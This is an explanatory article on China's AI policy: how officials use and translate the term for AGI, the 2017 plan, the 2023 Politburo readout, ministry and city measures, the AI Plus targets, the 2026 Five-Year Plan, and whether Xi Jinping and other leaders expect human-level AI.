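# China's pursuit of frontier AI and its leaders' views on AGI and superintelligence

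## What does the question mean, and who decides AI policy in China?

China's government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since at least 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council added AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. Chinese companies build models that compete with American ones, and the founders of several say they are working towards machines as capable as people. Analysts outside China disagree about what China's leaders are working towards.

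Their disagreement mixes two questions. The first is whether the Chinese government and companies act together to keep China at the frontier of AI. The second is whether China's leaders expect, with hope or dread, that AI will match or surpass human ability. Americans who speak of a race between the two countries tend to assume the answer to both is yes.

A country can make a large national push on AI without its leaders having superintelligence in mind. China appears to have done this with its 2017 plan, which drew ministries, local governments, research institutes and private firms into AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation, and saw it as similar to other sectors in which China had already competed well. Later spending can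 be read the same way. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to build human-level AI. When the Believer pointed to a $47 billion round of state investment in semiconductors, the Skeptic replied that narrower economic or military concerns could also justify it.

People can also believe AGI is possible without pushing to build it, or while wanting to slow it down. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, has argued since 2015 that machines could surpass the human brain. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

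Four terms recur in these arguments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary and it matters which one a speaker is using. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier model is one that is at or near the best in the world at the time, and a company can train one without holding any view on AGI. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

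That last idea is a common reason for thinking that a small lead in AI could become a lasting one. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) connect it with the 2017 plan's goal of a "first-mover advantage". They argue that such an advantage in AI implies an ever-widening gap, because AI may learn to generate better versions of itself. This is their inference, and the goal alone doesn't show that the planners shared it, since planners would also want a first-mover advantage in industries such as batteries.

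### One Chinese term, two meanings

Official Chinese texts use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence" and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", so translators can write either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". To an English reader, "AGI" suggests a machine that rivals the human mind, while "general-purpose AI" might describe a chatbot that also writes code and reads X-rays.

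Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term means AGI, and some have taken both positions. Hannas and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined hundreds of Chinese documents in 2022. They concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, equal or exceed human intelligence. Two of them, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, were more definite in a later interview with Kuo, published as *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. They said their team had read thousands of documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They added that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

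This is good evidence of how people who write on AI use the term, but weaker evidence of what a drafting office in the Party leadership means by it, since officials may have picked up the phrase without adopting the research programme behind it.

CSET's own translators, by contrast, usually prefer "general purpose AI". In a note to their English version of an interview by Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, they explain that Chinese writers usually have broad capability in mind, not a likeness to human cognition. But the general AI that Zhu describes in the interview is much closer to a mind than "general purpose" suggests. Zhu, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, requires it to complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions from its own values, and he tests for it with a method inspired by the developmental testing of infants.

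Translation can affect whether a Chinese statement seems to be about AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, used a term that has been translated in two ways. Irene and Westgarth's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* reported that "AGI" had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translated the same passage as "general artificial intelligence" and added a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which described it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition doesn't specify a level of ability. It is safest to read the term on its own as interest in broadly capable AI, and to infer more only where the surrounding text compares machines with people or gives a date.

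### Four levels of belief

"Taking AI seriously" can refer to at least four beliefs. The sentence after each is an invented example of what an official who held that belief might say.

1. **AI is an important technology.** "AI will make our factories, hospitals and county offices work better."
2. **AI is decisive for national power.** "The country that leads in AI will lead in industry and in war, and we cannot afford to come second."
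3. **AI can reach human level.** "Machines will one day do any mental work a person can do, and our schools and laws are not ready."
4. **AI is likely to become superintelligent within years.** "By the early 2030s these systems will outdo our best scientists, so every other plan depends on how we handle this one."

Most confusion comes from mixing up the second belief and the third. Governments have also considered steel, oil and nuclear weapons decisive for national power, so an official can call AI a strategic priority without taking any view on human-level machines. One text can express both beliefs. ChinaTalk reports that in February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition and that the field was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI. Only the remark about strong AI bears on AGI.

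The third and fourth levels of belief differ in how soon AGI is expected. Huang Tiejun's forecasts for AGI have been around 2045, which puts him at the third level. ChinaTalk uses the slang "AGI-pilled" only for people who think AI will likely surpass humans across essentially all relevant cognitive domains within years rather than decades, and who would invest on a large scale accordingly. That is close to the fourth level. People at any level may be hopeful or afraid.

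### Who decides

The Communist Party holds political power in China, and state bodies answer to it. Xi Jinping, the general secretary, leads the Party together with the Politburo, which has 24 members and an inner Standing Committee. Party commissions give direction in particular fields. The one closest to AI research is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party revived in 2023 under Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member. On the state side, the State Council, now led by Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans, including those of 2017 and 2025.

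Four bodies below them do most of the daily work. The table follows a map from Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, drawn up after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Sheehan warns that parts of the map are informed speculation.

| Body | Part in AI policy | Senior leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads AI Plus; works on computing and data infrastructure | Ding Xuexiang, with strong ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng |
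| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on science; funds large national projects; serves as the office of the science commission | Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes industrial uses; sets technical standards and tests products | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |

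Influence among them has shifted toward the NDRC. MOST was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan and certainly led its implementation, but it has had less to do with domestic regulation since 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, Sheehan writes, the leadership was alarmed by the gap with the United States and apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the government. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026).

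This division of labour affects what the written record covers. An economic planner, an internet regulator and an industry ministry will write about adoption, content control and standards, whatever the Politburo thinks about superintelligence. MOST is the ministry responsible for advising on where the science is going, and much of that advice is never published.

Local governments turn the central leadership's phrases into programmes. Within weeks of the Politburo's April 2023 statement, the city of Beijing issued two documents on general AI. Heide reports that they included a plan to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud arm and a local supercomputing centre, with priority for model developers in the city. Anhui and Guangdong announced their own initiatives.

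Seven companies come up again and again:

- **DeepSeek** is a start-up under Liang Wenfeng that, as of early 2025, drew all its funding from its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer.
- **Alibaba** is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that trains its own models and invests in start-ups.
- **Zhipu**, also called Z.ai, is a start-up founded by the scientist Tang Jie, with state-led funds among its investors.
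- **Moonshot AI** is a start-up under Yang Zhilin, with Alibaba as a major backer.
- **ByteDance** owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin.
- **Tencent** runs WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.
- **Huawei** makes telecoms equipment and designs AI chips.

### How to weigh an official text

Party leaders argue in private and announce the result in fixed phrases called *tifa* (提法). Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, gives outsiders tests for identifying them. A genuine *tifa* carries a political judgement, and Party media repeat it word for word. It traces back to a leader or leading body and appears in documents sent to Party organs. Its place in those documents shows its importance. Wang warns against counting how often a word occurs in a speech, a popular way to measure Chinese interest in AI.

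The weight of a Chinese policy document depends first on who issued it and their rank. CSIS, a Washington research institute, considers the general secretary's report to the Party Congress, held every five years, arguably the most authoritative document in the system. A Politburo readout, the short official summary of a meeting, also conveys the leadership's collective position. In Politburo study sessions, an outside expert lectures the members. CSIS considers these sessions important signals of what the leaders care about, though choosing a topic does not commit them to the lecturer's views. State Council opinions rank next, followed by joint documents from ministries and then local measures.

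Directives from high-ranking bodies can still be unclear. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (2025) collects central directives from 1949 to 2023 and sorts them by clarity, building on an older scheme that divides directives into those that prohibit, authorise or stay ambiguous. A Politburo call to "attach importance" to something has the highest authority, but officials have to guess what to do about it. Wang notes that many *tifa* resolve a conflict between goals by requiring the Party to pursue both. A text that pairs AI development with AI security therefore gives little indication of which the leaders would sacrifice.

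The documents that follow high-level policy statements are often more informative than the statements themselves. The State Council addressed its *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) to every provincial government and to all its ministries and commissions. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, co-signed by the CAC, the NDRC and other bodies, then gave unusual detail on large models and agents in aerospace, pharmaceuticals and semiconductors. Officials will look there to learn what AI Plus requires of a factory, and these documents can also show whether a lofty phrase about general AI led to anything.

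The outlet matters most for press articles. *People's Daily* is the Party's official mouthpiece, and its front page is addressed mainly to the Party's own bureaucracy, according to the China Media Project. The *Global Times* has the same publisher, but Alice Miller cites it in *Valedictory*, her farewell article on methods of China-watching, as the prime example of a commercial publication whose value to analysts is debatable. Scrutiny also varies within the official press. Miller writes that some commentary is sent to the paramount leader for review, while other pieces are lightly edited and rely on the author's self-censorship.

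A signed article by a scholar therefore ranks well below a Politburo readout, even in *People's Daily*. Logogram argues, however, that experts have considerable leeway where top-level policy is unsettled, so their statements give some indication of what they think, although a prominent figure may sometimes be repeating a message on instruction. If so, open disagreement among Chinese scientists about AGI would suggest that the leadership has not set an official position.

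Public texts leave out a great deal. China also has an internal press (*neibu*, 内部) for authorised readers. Judging by the examples that have reached foreign libraries, Miller finds it comparable in scale to the open press and much less censored, and Wang says the real policy debates happen there. Briefings for leaders rarely become public; DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* is a translation of one from 2018. Even the NDRC's role as coordinator of AI policy has never been publicly announced. Sheehan had heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it.

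Classified programmes are even harder for outsiders to see. In May 2026 state television showed Ding Xuexiang touring a Huawei chip research laboratory that Trivium China described as secretive, so outsiders saw it when the state chose to show it. A secret AGI project on the largest scale would be difficult to hide because of the chips, electricity and well-known researchers it would need, but a small project or a ministry's secret contingency plan might leave no public trace.

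## What do China's official plans say about AGI?

China's public plans on AI contain little about AGI. The Chinese term that can mean AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is rare in the State Council's 2017 plan. The Politburo used it in April 2023, and a ministry and several local governments began using it within months. It is missing from the goals of AI Plus, the adoption programme of August 2025, but reappeared in one sentence of the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. That sentence is the clearest official sign of interest in something beyond today's chatbots, though it includes no deadline or figures and names nobody responsible.

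### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) opened by predicting that AI would profoundly change human society and the world. The plan called AI a strategic technology that leads the future (引领未来的战略性技术) and a new focus of international competition. It said the main developed countries already treated AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security.

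The plan presents AI as decisive for national power, but the research it describes is less sweeping. It lists five areas on which the field was concentrating: learning from large amounts of data, processing several media together, combining human and machine intelligence, collective intelligence, and autonomous systems. It also describes brain-inspired intelligence as gathering strength. General AI is not on the list, and Heide finds that this plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems. Zilan Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that where the term did appear in 2017, it could safely be translated as "general-purpose AI".

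The plan's target of world leadership by 2030 is relative to other countries, so China could reach it without anyone building a human-level machine. The follow-up was also modest by the standards of a national crash programme. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate puts spending on the plan's "AI megaproject" at about $300 million and says the money went to dozens of small research projects.

The 2017 plan already said that AI would change the world, but it was mostly not about AGI. Similar language in a document from 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the leadership has changed its mind.

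### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo met to review the economy. It discussed weak demand, public spending and the property market, and its readout also contained this sentence, which Heide identifies as the first in a Politburo readout to promote general AI:

> 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险。

In the stronger translation, the leaders asked the country to attach importance to developing *artificial general intelligence*; in the weaker one, the term is *general-purpose AI*. In both, they also asked it to build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, so the sentence could be a response to the prospect of machines that rival people, or to a very popular chatbot that no Chinese company could yet match.

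The sentence's meaning can't be settled from its grammar, and people who read it at the time disagreed about it. The South China Morning Post, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, wrote "AGI" but explained it as a more powerful version of current AI technologies, which falls well short of a machine that matches people. In *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), analysts at the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities (浙商证券) defined the term as machines that think like people and can do many kinds of human work. But they advised investors to watch smart cars, homes, appliances and buildings, along with smart services in healthcare, elder care and education.

 

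A couple of months later, an opinion article in *People's Daily* referred to the Politburo meeting. According to ChinaTalk, the article contrasted "specialised AI" with "general-purpose AI" (通用人工智能), which it described as still in its "early stages".

That supports the weaker translation, "general-purpose AI". The article contrasts specialised systems, which recognise faces or recommend videos, with general ones, which can switch between tasks. A system could do that and still perform every task slightly worse than a newly trained professional. It would then be general-purpose AI in the article's sense, but not AGI.

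One opinion piece can't settle whether China's leaders mean human-level machines when they refer to AGI. Researchers who do mean human-level machines also contrast them with "narrow" AI, and someone who expects AGI in 2045 could also write that it is in its early stages. Still, the Party press could have used this article to tell officials that the leaders were thinking about machines as able as people, and the article is about versatile software.

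Later usage in the electronics industry supports the same reading, because it treats general AI as something companies were already selling. In June 2024 the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2024) wrote that AI had already entered a stage of general AI "represented by large models" (以大模型为代表). If the term meant AGI, the newspaper was announcing that AGI had begun to arrive by mid-2024. In April 2025 the China Centre for Information Industry Development (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, surveyed the "general AI industry" and measured it by the market for large language models.

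### The industry ministry's list

The first national follow-up came from the industry ministry, MIIT. On 13 September 2023, it invited bids for work on "future industries", according to *加大未来产业建设力度 数据将成关键生产要素与核心资源* by the journalist Guo (郭, 2023). MIIT's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023) lists four of these industries: the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI (通用人工智能).

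MIIT used a method called *jiebang guashuai* (揭榜挂帅), roughly "take down the notice and take command". A ministry posts a list of problems, and organisations volunteer to solve them by a fixed date. Any company or public institution registered in China could apply by 10 November, alone or leading a group with up to four partners. Each province could put forward about fifteen projects in each of the four fields. This method suits finding promising suppliers better than it suits starting a single national effort to build AGI.

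The tasks themselves are in *通用人工智能揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, the call's list for general AI. It starts with chips, computing clusters and data, and its targets for 2025 are specific:

- A training chip should have at least 128 gigabytes of memory and perform more than 500 trillion calculations a second at half precision, a number format common in AI training.
- A computing cluster should scale to at least 1,024 cards and deliver more than 500 petaflops, or 500 quadrillion calculations a second.
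- After a fault, the cluster should be able to resume training within minutes on models that use the Transformer, the design behind most language models.

The first two targets are consistent with each other. At 500 trillion calculations a second each, 1,024 cards would provide 512 petaflops, just over the required total. The ministry appears to have pictured about a thousand domestic chips of the kind it was asking for, connected to train language models.

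The ministry's 1,024 "cards" (卡) are the minimum for a contest to prove that Chinese chips work together, and the contest doesn't limit what Chinese firms may build. The word "cards" covers any AI accelerator, not only GPUs, the graphics chips that Nvidia sells. ChinaTalk's Skeptic is therefore wrong to describe this as a plan for data centres with "just 1,024 GPUs", but right that the number is very small beside American clusters. American companies were building clusters of around 100,000 chips by early 2025, about a hundred times the ministry's minimum. An official who thought that human-level AI was near and depended on enormous computing power would have had reason to ask for more.

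I think the other technologies on this list are weak evidence that MIIT did not take general AI seriously, though people often cite them as a sign of this. A ministry can group technologies by how immature they are without thinking them equally important.

MIIT listed general AI among prospective industries. Guo reports that Ren Aiguang, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, told a conference that month that manufacturing was the main field for future industries.

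A further round followed in 2025, under the title *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025), which refers to the AI industry and its uses in "new industrialisation" and no longer contains the term for general AI. Its technical goals are more ambitious than before, with hardware targets closer to the frontier. It calls for a Chinese training chip that reaches at least 90% of the half-precision performance of advanced foreign chips by 2027. It also calls for a cluster that can serve models of more than 100 billion parameters to many users at once, with the first piece of an answer arriving within 200 milliseconds.

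### Beijing's measures

Cities and provinces acted before the ministry. The longest text available in English is Beijing Municipality's *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing*, dated 30 May 2023, a month after the Politburo met. The AGORA database, which collects AI laws and policies, lists the measures as proposed, not enacted. Heide treats them as guidelines for the city's departments.

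The measures have 21 points. Three concern computing power, three concern data, and five cover research on large models and approaches beyond them. Six cover uses in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, self-driving cars and city management. The last four deal with supervision. Heide notes that city officials called the need for computing power "urgent" and planned to borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

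The English translation uses "AGI" throughout, which reads oddly in places. Under point 12, Beijing is to promote the use of "AGI technologies" in government services, such as answering residents' questions about policy. Human-level AI did not exist in May 2023, but the city could use a large language model to answer such questions, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation there.

In Point 11, by contrast, the city commits to building a basic theory of general AI and exploring new paths to it, including general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a robot or other body) and brain-inspired intelligence. The same Chinese term therefore refers in one document both to a product for the service counter and to a distant goal that researchers still have to discover how to reach. A translator who uses one English equivalent for all 21 points will get some of them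 wrong.

Beijing is also unusual because it is home to the Beijing Academy of AI and many of the country's leading AI companies, and some of the scientists there had been working towards general AI for years. Point 11 may owe more to them than to the Politburo. According to ChinaTalk, the initiatives in Anhui and Guangdong were similarly mixed. Local officials pooled computing power and data for large models, and discussed brain-inspired AI and models that reason about causes, while the detailed provisions focused on healthcare, government services, urban management and autonomous driving.

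### AI Plus and its percentages

The State Council dated its opinions on AI Plus 21 August 2025 and released them five days later. It wanted AI to "reshape humanity's paradigms of production and living" and to bring about revolutionary leaps in productive forces, a Marxist term for the means and skills with which a society produces things. The six fields the document covers are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It mentions crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts.

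Neither the programme's goals nor its paragraph on models mentions 通用人工智能 (AGI), a term the Politburo had used two years earlier. In the paragraph on models, the State Council asked for stronger basic theory, work on several technical paths at once, new model architectures and more efficient training. Elsewhere it called for breakthroughs in technology for very large computing clusters and encouraged researchers to enter AI's "uncharted territories". A laboratory pursuing AGI could find support in all of these requests.

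What it did set were adoption targets, and people regularly misreport them. The Chinese text, from the State Council (国务院, 2025), reads for 2027:

> 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%

The adoption rate (普及率) of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and AI agents is to exceed 70%. The 2030 target uses the same wording but raises the figure to 90%. The 2035 target has no percentage and is for China to have fully entered the stage of a "smart economy and smart society".

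The targets therefore measure how widely certain products are used. The State Council's examples of "smart terminals" include connected cars, AI-enabled phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. The 70% figure does not mean that AI is to make up 70% of the economy, do 70% of the work or be present in 70% of companies.

The targets do not specify what the 70% is a percentage of, which could be people, households, firms or devices in use. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which published a translation on the evening of the release, interpreted the first target as AI tools becoming daily necessities for over 70% of people in China. That is a reasonable guess, because Chinese statistics on internet use apply the same word to the share of the population that is online, but the State Council did not write it. If every second person owned an AI-enabled phone and nobody used an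 agent, China could be close to the target or far from it, depending on how statisticians counted devices and people and interpreted the target's "such as".

Georgetown's English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, although the Chinese word is the same in both places. It also omits the words for "and other applications", which the Geopolitechs version keeps. A reader of Georgetown's version might conclude that the government had set two different measures for two specific products.

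China could pass 90% adoption in 2030 with models no better than those of 2025 if enough people bought AI-equipped phones. It could also miss that target even if a Chinese laboratory trained the most capable model in the world. The targets require officials to spread AI, but they don't measure how close anyone is to AGI.

### One sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 ranks above all the ministry documents and steers both ministries and provinces. The government drafts it from recommendations by the Party's Central Committee and submits it to the national legislature. DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the plan points out that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular, and the first since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. The previous plan is therefore a poor comparison, since it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT was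 released.

General AI comes up in chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms. The relevant sentence in the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* is this:

> 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径。

The government is to encourage innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence (many systems acting together). It is also to explore ways to develop general AI, and to promote general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel (推动通用大模型和行业专用模型同步发展).

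Qian argues that these two sentences make the older translation untenable, because the plan explicitly distinguishes AGI from general-purpose large models and treats them as separate tracks. She is right that 通用人工智能 in the 2026 plan can't simply mean chatbots and similar systems. If it did, the government would be asking researchers to explore how general-purpose AI might be developed, then in the next line asking companies to deploy that same technology in industry. The drafters had a term for today's versatile models, and they used a different one for the technology they don't yet know how to develop.

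Her phrase "separate tracks" goes further than the text. Both sentences are in the same paragraph, and nothing in it rules out large models as the path to general AI. Engineers already build agents and multimodal systems on top of large models. The word 通用 ("general") in the second sentence also marks a contrast with models for a single industry, the same contrast of breadth as in 2023. The plan clearly distinguishes existing models from a more general future AI, but it doesn't make clear how capable that AI should be, and it has no definition that mentions human ability. The sentence fits the open-ended meaning that Hannas and colleagues proposed in 2022. "AGI" is now the better translation, as long as readers don't take it as a promise of superintelligence.

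The idea also predates the national plan. In May 2023, point 11 of the city of Beijing's measures listed the exploration of paths to general AI separately from work on large models, and it also named agents and embodied intelligence. The State Council's 2017 list already included collective intelligence, the processing of several media and autonomous systems. The change in 2026 is that a research goal the city had set three years earlier is now part of the national plan.

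### How much weight can one sentence bear?

The plan's clause on general AI is twelve characters long, in a document of about 64,000 Chinese characters and 62 chapters. The term appears nowhere else in the main text of the chapters on industry, science and digital policy, and Qian notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. Inclusion alone doesn't make a subject a priority, because Five-Year Plans cover a very wide range of subjects. This one also covers camper vans, village toilets, and the confusing menus and charges of internet television.

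Counting words is a crude method, and the verbs are more informative. Officials read them as a scale of urgency, and the plan's wording on AI and related technologies covers a wide part of it:

| Subject | Chinese wording | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials, biomanufacturing | 采取超常规措施……取得决定性突破 | Take extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
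| Basic theory and core technologies of AI | 加快突破 | Speed up breakthroughs |
| AI Plus | 全面实施 | Implement in full |
| Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence | 鼓励 | Encourage |
| General AI | 探索 | Explore |
| Very large computing clusters for AI | 论证建设 | Examine the case for building |

"Explore" is a mild instruction, and the drafters also used it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays. It is partly the natural word for a goal that nobody knows how to reach, since planners can hardly order a decisive breakthrough without knowing in what. The line on computing clusters is harder to explain this way, because very large clusters are an established technology and American companies were treating them as the main route to AGI. In March 2026 the Chinese government was still asking whether to build them, at least as a state project, which doesn't fit a leadership convinced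 that it is in an urgent race to AGI.

The plans' strongest language about AI concerns its uses. The government wants to seize the "commanding heights" of AI application in industry (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). The figure for the plan period in the state newspaper China Daily's explainer on the 15th Five-Year Plan is the value of AI-related industries, at more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.47 trillion).

The plan's other goals also suggest that the government isn't preparing for AGI within the decade. Urban unemployment is to stay below 5.5% through 2030, and output per person is to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires growth of a little under 5% a year. The employment chapter has one line about how AI, other new technologies and changes in the external environment affect jobs. Officials who expected machines to match people at most mental work within the decade would have reason to doubt both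 targets. They might keep those doubts out of a public plan, though, so the plan is evidence of what the government is preparing for, but only indirect evidence of what its leaders privately expect.

Even so, twelve characters in a Five-Year Plan can have practical effects. Qian describes how state-backed laboratories already present AGI-oriented research as a contribution to AI Plus by stressing agents or scientific uses. Their directors can now cite the national plan to justify pursuing AGI itself. Ministries that want to fund unusual approaches can cite it too, as can provincial governments with robotics industries to support.

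The early follow-up suggests that officials find economic and adoption goals easiest to carry out. On 31 July 2026 Chongqing, a south-western municipality that ranks as a province, issued its own five-year AI plan. The headline goals in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) include core smart-economy industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and an adoption rate of over 90% for smart terminals and agents, a target copied from AI Plus.

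## Do Xi Jinping and other leaders expect AGI or superintelligence?

Xi Jinping, Premier Li Qiang and other top Chinese leaders are not known to have publicly predicted that AI will match people at most mental work, let alone that superintelligence will arrive within years. Xi has said since 2018 that AI is a strategic technology and that China needs it to compete. A few phrases hint at a belief that AI can reach human level, but none is a forecast.

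The table lists the main statements, with the highest level that each one clearly supports.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Gist | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi, to the Politburo | AI pulls other technologies along and helps China gain the initiative in global competition | 2 |
| Around 2024 | Yin Hejun, science minister, in an official magazine | AI is the biggest variable in national competitiveness | 2 |
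| Early 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | China will not blindly follow trends | 1 |
| April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | China must get ahead in AI, rely on itself and concentrate on applications | 2 |
| January 2026 | Xi, to ministers and provincial leaders | AI is changing how people produce, live, learn and work | 1 |
| February 2026 | Li, to the State Council | China should use AI commercially on a large scale | 1 |
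| November 2026 | Li, at an internet conference | AI is part of a "systemic transformation" that must serve people | 1 |

### Two Politburo sessions

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, about six and a half years apart. At the first, on 31 October 2018, he said AI had a "lead goose" effect, meaning that progress in AI would pull other industries along behind it. In the official account, which DigiChina translated as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), he also called AI an important means for China to gain the initiative in global technology competition. He said AI was already affecting the structure of international politics and economics.

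This clearly states the second level, that AI is decisive for national power. Bishop (2018), who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, concluded the same day that the Party saw AI as the main technology battleground of the future and expected the winner to gain huge economic, social and military advantages. The military part is Bishop's inference, as Xi mentioned national security and policing in the official account, but not weapons.

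Xi also urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier and look for disruptive breakthroughs, which is consistent with wanting AGI. But he spent much more of the speech on uses of AI, including in factories, hospitals, sports, care for the elderly and domestic service.

The second session took place on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. The official headline called for the country to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications", in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, with companies leading the work. He asked for government procurement and tax policy to support AI, and for schools to teach it at every stage. He also admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and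 core technologies, according to CSIS's bilingual text, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025).

The two translations differ on the speech's most competitive phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势. CSET translates it as "seize this critical moment and win superiority", and CSIS as "take the lead and gain an advantage", which is closer to the Chinese. An official could use the CSIS wording about electric cars. "Superiority" sounds more like a race that only one country can win, so someone who read only the CSET translation might think Xi was saying more about AGI than he was.

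### What might a believer have said instead?

In the published account, Xi did not compare the abilities of machines with those of people or give the Politburo any idea of when AI might surpass humans. He probably would have done both if he had expected AI to outdo the best scientists by the early 2030s.

If Xi expected AGI, he would also have had reason to put training the most powerful models ahead of everything else. But he gives computing power only half a sentence, asking for coordinated planning of the infrastructure, and gives much more space to education and talent. A leader who thought machines would soon do most mental work might still want more engineers for the next few years, but he would have to wonder what children now starting school were being prepared for. He would probably also have been warier of calling AI an "international public good" and offering to help poorer countries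 build their own capabilities.

Some of the speech would fit a leader who expects superintelligence. Xi wanted AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research, and most accounts of an intelligence explosion begin with AI speeding up research. But he was talking about science in every field and didn't mention AI systems improving themselves. His insistence on domestic chips isn't evidence either way, since a country would badly need its own chips whether it expected superintelligence or wanted to run its factories without depending on American suppliers.

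The emphasis on applications is the most informative part, because someone who expected superintelligence within years would probably not emphasize adoption most unless he wanted to hide what he thought.

### Did Xi call AI "epoch-making"?

The strongest description of AI attributed to Xi comes from a speech to ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing on 20 January 2026. He called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relayed a South China Morning Post report. He also reportedly warned officials against a reckless spending race.

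The phrase does not appear in the Chinese government text of the speech, which came out three months later in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In it, Xi says that a new technological revolution "represented by AI" (以人工智能为代表) is rapidly creating new ways of producing, living, learning and working, along with some hidden dangers. Xi may still have said "epoch-making", since Party editors revise speeches before printing them, or the newspaper may have taken the words from another official account. Without the Chinese wording, the quotation is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

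The "epoch-making" quote wouldn't change much if it were genuine, because it would be a strong expression of the second level of belief. Tom's Hardware also reports that Xi grouped AI with quantum computing and biotechnology as a frontier technology, a label that doesn't imply he expects AI to think.

The account of Xi's warning also needs correcting. In the *Qiushi* text he is talking about "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), his term for advanced, technology-driven industry, which includes AI and many other technologies. He tells officials not to rush in all at once or follow fashion, and not to throw away the country's strength in traditional industries. A few lines earlier, he says they should weigh costs against returns when they build infrastructure, and should not waste money by building too far ahead of need. That would apply to a half-empty data centre, though he doesn't mention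 one.

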